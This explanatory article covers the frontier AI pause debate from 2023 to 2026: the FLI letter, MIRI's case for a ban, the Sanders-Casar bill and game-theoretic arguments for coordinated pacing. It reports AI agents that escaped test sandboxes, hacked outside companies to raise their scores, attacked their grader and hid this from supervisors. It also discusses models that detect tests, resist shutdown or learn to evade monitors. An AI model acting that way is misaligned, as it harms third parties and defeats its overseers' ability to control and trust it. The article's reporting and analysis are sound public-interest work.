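# A coordinated pause on frontier AI: the arguments for and against, and the place of hunger strikes in the campaign

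## What a pause on frontier AI means and who has called for one since 2023

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary halt to training AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and only a few companies can afford to build them. The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop such training for six months. No pause followed. By September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all speaking in favour of a slower pace, but they had in mind something milder than the 2023 proposal, while many campaigners wanted something much stricter.

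### How a frontier model is made and which step a pause would stop

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on text, images and video, much of it from the internet. The network predicts a piece of the data, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Repeating this enough times takes many thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre for weeks or months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in this process. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the software strengthens behaviour that scores highly. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question.

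The 2023 proposal would have paused only the largest training runs. People could have kept using ChatGPT, and companies could have kept refining their existing models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the pause would have affected "a very small pool of actors". The institute suggested measuring runs by training compute, which most researchers considered a good proxy for how powerful a model would be, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. The proxy is imperfect because better methods extract more capability from the same amount of compute (researchers call this algorithmic efficiency), so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models each year.

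Training and inference have also become harder to separate. A model runs during reinforcement learning, often with the ability to execute code, so it can do damage before release. When OpenAI halted some of its work in the summer of 2026, it stopped certain inference inside its research clusters as well as training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

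### Alignment, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Most arguments for a pause start from alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Training rewards a measurable score, which can differ from what the developers intended. A model may learn to get the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts a serious case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. While taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the sealed system meant to hold them, got onto the internet and broke into other companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score.

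Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Some fear that people could not correct a misaligned superintelligence once it was running, because it would outthink them.

One possible route there is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company had not reached it. However, Anthropic's model Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the process was starting to happen across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control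 the results. If he is right, there will be less time to check each model as checking becomes more important.

### Unilateral pauses, coordinated pauses, pacing and bans

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops alone. OpenAI partly paused after the Hugging Face break-in. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its research systems, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller-scale work continued in the meantime. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August 2026, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. A unilateral pause depends on the developer's judgement of its own models, and judgements differ. Days before OpenAI announced its measures, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic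 had once promised to stop training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes.

A coordinated, or conditional, pause is one that each developer joins only if the other major developers do too. The clearest example from a company is Anthropic's June 2026 publication, which said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Anthropic also warned that if a single company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may prefer that all slow down, but each loses by slowing alone.

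Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities. Amodei proposed it in his September 2026 essay, writing that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take the time they need to align and safeguard each model. Embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's, would confirm that they had done so.

A ban has no fixed end, and its advocates usually aim it at superintelligence rather than all AI. The best-known example, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

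People in the debate use these words loosely. OpenAI described an actual halt in a post with "pacing" in the title, and newspapers reported that Anthropic had called for a pause when it had asked only for the means to have one. When somebody endorses "slowing down", it helps to check which of the four they mean.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments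 to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

The letter described a race to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or develop minds that might eventually replace humans, and it argued that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions. It also cited OpenAI's statement in February that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used, and said that point had come.

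Labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. Governments were meanwhile to build up regulators, track large pools of computing power, introduce watermarking and liability rules, and fund safety research. The institute conceded within days that this work would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would channel the political will to do it. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules for resuming them.

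Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the first day that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how verification would work. The institute gave the compute threshold two days later in its answers to questions, but verification remained unresolved.

More than 1,100 people had signed by then, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures. The letter had leaked before the institute was ready, and in the first days pranksters or malicious users added the names of people who had never signed.

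None of the leading developers agreed to stop. Mollman (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, liked the spirit of the letter but saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". Asked why he could not just email his engineers, he said that others would carry on. Microsoft declined to comment. An Anthropic spokesperson called the debate helpful and referred reporters to an earlier blog post. In mid-April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Business Insider reported that Altman agreed with parts of it and said OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months before release. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so by his account it had no successor to GPT-4 in training to pause.

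People outside the labs disagreed about the letter, and those disagreements have lasted. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, called the moratorium a terrible idea that only government force could implement. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also objected, but because they thought the letter exaggerated what the models could do and drew attention away from harms already under way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

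### What happened during the six months

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was deliberately short, to make agreement easy, and it did not call for a pause or say what anyone should do. Altman and Amodei, who had not signed the March letter, signed the statement, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the two most-cited computer scientists in the world, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Sceptics suspected public relations, or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. The signatures at least show that the executives' refusal to pause did not rest on a public denial of the risk.

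A week earlier, Altman had proposed that superintelligence projects would eventually need outside control by something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect and to restrict deployment, as Fortune (2023) reported. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and Britain called a summit on frontier AI for November.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, concedes in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that a pause "never materialized" and that the race had if anything intensified. In the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory, complained of plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, described a more modest aim, which was to make experts' fears known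 and see how people responded. By that standard the letter did well. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with making it respectable to voice deep fears about AI, though the investor Reid Hoffman told Axios that the letter's authors had lost credibility with developers. It is hard to say how much of the change in mood the letter caused, since millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time in the same months.

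Amodei later judged that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have learned little from studying them during a pause. The letter's defenders can answer that its purpose was to build rules and regulators before they were needed, which did not require better models.

### Chronology, March 2023 to December 2026

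- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute asks for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI, a protest group, in the Netherlands.
- 30 May 2023: Leading researchers and AI executives sign the Statement on AI Risk.
- 22 September 2023: The six months end without a pause.
- September 2025: Protesters go on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London.
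- 22 October 2025: Public figures and researchers call for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic becomes the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.
- Late July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its frontier training.
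- Early September 2026: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI writes that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace, in a passage that Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his essay on pacing, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse its direction, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.
- 23 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence.
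- November 2026: Campaigners hold another hunger strike over frontier AI.

### The positions and the questions that divide them

Some people want development stopped until someone can show that superintelligence would be safe. Others, now including the heads of the largest AI companies, want to keep building but to slow down together. Opponents of both positions want to press ahead because of AI's benefits or because they fear ceding the lead to China. Some safety researchers share the worry about losing control of AI but expect a pause to backfire, and some critics think the talk of extinction is a distraction.

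Much of the disagreement about a pause is over facts or forecasts. People disagree about what researchers would do with the extra time, and whether unused chips and methods would accumulate into an overhang, allowing a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. They also disagree about whether inspectors could tell that a developer had stopped, and whether the United States and China would agree to a pause. Campaigners who doubt that companies or governments will act without pressure have turned to protest, including hunger strikes, but it is disputed whether this has influenced anyone.

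## The case for stopping until superintelligence can be shown to be safe

The strictest position is that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has shown it would be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for a version of this longer than almost anyone. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hoping to bring about superintelligence quickly. He soon came to think this would be fatal unless somebody solved alignment first, and MIRI spent most of two decades on the theory of alignment. In January 2024 MIRI announced that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that its priority was now to persuade governments to halt frontier development.

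Yudkowsky had already made that demand in public. In an essay for Time on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite halt instead of the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, dated a week earlier. The halt would cover large training runs worldwide, with no exemption for governments or militaries, and he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The airstrikes got most of the attention, and Yudkowsky replied that he meant states enforcing a treaty and that he opposed violence by individuals. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the case at book length as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

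### The argument in steps

The book and MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) make much the same argument, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that outthink people at nearly everything, and they will probably succeed if nobody stops them.
2. No known method reliably gives such a system the goals that its developers choose.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity, so nobody could undo the failure.
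4. Therefore development should stop until someone shows that it would be safe.

Several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the human brain marks the upper limit of intelligence. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. A company can also copy a program onto thousands of machines, but it cannot copy a human expert.

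The premise about goals follows from how developers make these systems. Many different aims would produce the same high-scoring behaviour in training, and nobody can yet read a model's internal numbers well enough to tell which aims it has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people's ancestors for passing on their genes. A taste for sweet things helped because sugar supplied energy, but once people had the technology, they invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost none. Nobody watching early humans would have predicted that. Similarly, a system that behaved well in training might pursue something strange once it had options it didn't have in training.

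A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them. More energy and computing power would help it achieve almost any goal, and so would avoiding shutdown. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence. People could be an obstacle to getting those resources or staying switched on, or might build a rival system.

### Why there would be no second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failure. Early aircraft crashed, investigators worked out why, and later aircraft were safer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't learn this way with superintelligence, because they can only test a system while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. A capable system might also detect that it was being tested, which would give it a reason to behave well whatever its goals were.

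They compare aligning a superintelligence with three other problems that have defeated careful engineers. A space probe is out of reach after launch, so a small mistake can end the mission. In a nuclear reactor, the margin between steady operation and a runaway reaction is narrow, and events can move faster than the operators can respond. In computer security, an intelligent opponent searches for the one flaw that the designers missed. They say alignment would combine all of these difficulties.

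The argument holds even if extinction is less certain than the book's title implies. Suppose that building superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability *p*, and that building it after a long halt would do so with a lower probability *q*. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save (*p* − *q*) × 8 billion lives in expectation. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million, not counting future generations. Supporters of a halt weigh these lives against the benefits of superintelligence, which a halt would mostly delay rather than prevent, although people who died in the meantime would miss them.

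However, *q* does have to be lower than *p*. If researchers can learn little about aligning superintelligence without more capable models to study, a halt postpones the danger without reducing it. The case for stopping therefore depends on an unstated fourth premise, that people would use the time well, which is probably the weakest of the four.

### Which step each group of critics rejects

Some critics doubt that the companies are close to building superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly through the economy and stay under human control. On that view, superintelligence is not coming soon, so the rest of the argument for stopping does not apply.

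Many researchers inside the companies accept that superintelligence may be near but are more hopeful about giving it the right goals. They expect to improve their methods by fixing the faults that each generation of models exposes before they build the next. Amodei's proposal to pace development relies on a similar expectation.

Others accept that alignment may fail but doubt that the first serious failure would be unrecoverable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that researchers would see many smaller alignment failures in weaker systems and could learn from them. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may also be able to use trusted systems to monitor less trusted ones. This disagreement matters most for a ban, because the risk of failure clearly justifies stopping only if the failure would be unrecoverable, and otherwise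 supports caution and good monitoring.

A last group could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion. Some of them think China would keep developing frontier AI, or that a halt would end in a dangerous rush. Others fear the government that would enforce the halt.

### Theory, observation and the incidents of 2026

Critics often complain that all this rests on theory. Yudkowsky worked out much of the argument before large language models existed, and the comparison with evolution is only an analogy. No AI system has tried to take over the world, and the models people use every day mostly do what their users ask.

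Supporters of a ban now cite incidents from 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes four besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In three, which Anthropic disclosed, Claude models got onto the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the fourth, a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

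This is evidence that developers cannot reliably give models the goals they choose. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide the cheating, so a simple misunderstanding does not explain their behavior. The agents were also hacking to score well on a test, which is a small example of instrumental convergence.

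The incidents provide much less evidence about whether a failure would be permanent. People found out what had happened, and OpenAI tightened its security and resumed training. A critic can fairly call these familiar security failures, at least one of which was caused by ordinary human error. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the repairs came after the failure, and that with a superintelligence there would be no chance to make them. That may be right, but the most important premise cannot be tested directly, because only the catastrophe itself could confirm it.

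### PauseAI's proposal

The protest group PauseAI wants a treaty to create an international AI safety agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would have to approve large training runs and the release of the resulting models. The agency would not allow anyone to train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. PauseAI's tests for whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4 include whether its training used more than 10^25 operations. Work on narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical scans, could continue.

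The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, as it is on a drug company that wants to sell a new medicine. But it is hard to say what would count as proof that a superintelligence is safe. A drug company can run a trial and stop it if the drug harms some of the volunteers. PauseAI's standard is a strong scientific consensus that researchers have solved alignment, and it accepts that this could take years or decades, or might never happen. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and would restrict some AI research as well as training.

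### The Statement on Superintelligence

PauseAI and MIRI are small organisations, but the same demand reached a far broader group on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. The 30-word statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Both conditions appear in the draft of an earlier bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026).

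The condition about public support does not come from Yudkowsky's argument. Even if every expert agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the public could still refuse it. The condition made the statement easier to sign for people whose main worries were jobs, human dignity or the power of technology companies. The institute's preamble mentions such concerns alongside extinction. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which no existing system can do.

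The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry and Meghan; and, from the American right, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. More than 100,000 people had added their names within days. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that position, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

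The statement lacks detail, which helped so many people agree to it. It does not specify which body would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, or how a prohibition would be enforced. It also leaves open whether companies could keep improving their models in the meantime, which might lead to superintelligence without any single step that was clearly forbidden.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

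Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have tried to supply the detail in a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in Britain are also pursuing a ban.

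The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The pause, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in PauseAI's proposal. The government could adjust the threshold each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The bill sets no deadline for the department to be ready, so a slow or hostile administration could prolong the pause indefinitely.

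After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientists would advise the department. Department officials would monitor frontier systems throughout development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built anyway.

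Under the proposed US bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The government could dissolve a company and take its assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years even if they had no part in the decisions, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

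The bill's international clauses are weaker. They would require the new department and the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, supported by coordination with allies and export controls. An American ban is not enough if the danger is that *anyone* builds superintelligence, but the bill can only bind Americans and instruct the president to negotiate. The day before Sanders introduced it, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

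### Whether the bill would outlaw models already on sale

Sanders and Casar, who sponsored *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their first summary included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition would plausibly have covered the leading chatbots, which already write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions about as well as many professionals.

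By 23 September the test had become stricter. The sponsors' later release, published in full as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a superintelligence either to exceed human performance "across most domains" or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. No system on sale is known to meet the second condition. Whether any meets the first depends on which humans a court uses for comparison. The best models of late 2026 arguably outperform an average adult at most kinds of written work, but not the best specialist in most fields. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by specifying all humans.

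Another clause of the bill would cover these models anyway. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include unauthorised hacking, deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even for use inside a company.

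Today's models appear to qualify, since the sponsors themselves warn in their release that AI models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided further evidence in November 2026. It estimated, in work cited by Reason, that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research and development accounted for most of the speed-up. The words "or greatly accelerate" leave a defence lawyer little room to argue that speeding up research is different from automating it.

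The bill as written would probably ban the leading models outright, not just pause them. Developers might keep a model legal by removing the offending capability under the department's supervision. This seems feasible for knowledge of biological weapons. It would be much harder for AI research, which consists largely of programming and running experiments, skills that many customers pay for. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it would indeed not pause smaller and more specialised ones.

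During the pause, people could keep using a released model that had none of these traits but was above the compute threshold. However, according to The Standard's account of the text, its developer could not fine-tune it, apparently even to correct a dangerous flaw. The criminal penalties cover reckless breaches as well as deliberate ones, so an engineer who ignored an obvious risk that a model had a banned trait could be liable. The sponsors could fix most of these problems with better drafting.

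### Support, objections and the bill's position in December 2026

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

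Some people who share much of the sponsors' concern still oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, and supports a federal AI agency. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let companies build more powerful systems once they had demonstrated adequate control "with high assurance to a capable independent authority". This is closer than the bill to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose premises support stopping until someone shows that superintelligence is safe. The bill contains no such condition, so developers who showed this would still need Congress to change the law.

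Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article from the American right, takes the dangers seriously but objects to giving a cabinet department the power to decide which advanced systems may proceed, partly because politicians could abuse it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised Sanders and Casar for raising the subject but asked for something "more measured".

Neither version of the bill had got beyond committee by early November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They will have more allies in the next Congress, because the Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House version, called for the party to make a pause and a ban its top priority from the first day. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding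 the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. Its drafters would have to specify what they were banning, because the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

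## The case for slowing down together

The heads of the largest AI companies have not backed a ban on superintelligence, but several of them now say the industry should slow down. Their companies continue to build stronger models. Some critics call this hypocrisy, but a company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reasons not to do so alone.

### Why a company that wants a slowdown may race anyway

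Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic argument.

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two rival AI companies both slow down, they have time for safety work and neither falls behind. If both race, they run the same risks without either getting ahead. A company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rival, and whatever the rival builds can still harm it.

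If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe", Axios reported.

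A commenter in a July forum discussion, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, doubted that it matters which company leads. If a capable AI can solve alignment, the commenter argued, any leading company will use it to do so, since no company wants to lose control of its own AI. If alignment is really hard, it doesn't matter which company fails. But alignment could also be just hard enough that only a careful developer would solve it, and Anthropic's argument depends on that case.

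The usual solution is a conditional commitment, in which each company promises to slow down as long as the other does, and to race if it catches the other racing. If both can detect a breach immediately, neither can get the 4 from racing alone or the 0 from slowing alone. The remaining outcomes are 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race, so both do better by slowing down.

Detection does not have to be perfect. Suppose a company that races in secret has probability *d* of being caught before it gains anything, after which both companies race. Its expected payoff is 4(1 − *d*) + 1*d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 it would get if both paused, as long as *d* is above one third. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, *d* would have to be above seven ninths. Inspections therefore have to be more reliable when companies expect to gain more from building superintelligence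 first.

Not everyone would accept the numbers in the table. Someone who thinks a race is safe might put its value at 3.5 for each company, because the benefits of AI would arrive sooner. Racing is then best for the companies both individually and together, so there is no dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares think a race to superintelligence kills the winner too, so they would replace both the 4 and the 1 with 0, and a company that believed them would lose nothing by slowing down. The dilemma exists only for people who think the race is dangerous but still worth winning, and the heads of the AI companies mostly talk as if they do.

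### Anthropic's proposal and the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, proposed a conditional commitment. The leading laboratories would set up a mechanism to slow or pause training together, giving alignment researchers and public institutions time to catch up. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic planned to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and its competitors to discuss the idea.

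The danger became less hypothetical in mid-July, when Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, detected an intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own AI agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei described the agents as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task, with individual agents sacrificing themselves to help the group succeed. The agents also tried to break into the software that was grading them.

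Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the agents were seeking a score and had no plan beyond that. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about what more capable agents with the same faults would do. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm of such agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July incident is evidence of the faults, but not of the rest of this forecast.

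Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic found out about Claude's three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May.

### What the employees asked for in "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July, after the first of these disclosures, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

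The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. They reason, in line with the payoff table, that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier at once.

The request was cautious enough to attract signatories who wanted different things, as their personal comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity's survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, referred only to a "possible need" for coordination, and wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan could work only internationally and warned that a bad version might make things worse.

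Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wrote in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the signatories' statement rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. Fist and Khan were uncertain about these claims but still favoured preparing, as long as the preparations would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

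### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed the statement within hours, and within about a month both announced that they had paused some of their own work. Headlines about a halt to AI training overstated how broad the pauses were.

OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then brought this work back one workload at a time under new controls. The reinforcement learning resumed with tighter security and wider monitoring, but the largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August.

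Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a pause of several weeks in "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic used the time to build a classifier, a program that looks for signs that a model is trying to escape or exploit its test environment. The classifier needed careful design because a model in training can learn to evade a monitor instead of learning to behave. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until staff could review them or improve the classifier.

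So both companies restarted because they had better security and monitoring, though neither had shown that its models were aligned. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. The system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) noted a weakness that OpenAI's own researchers had found in 2025: a model that knows about the monitoring can learn to hide its intentions.

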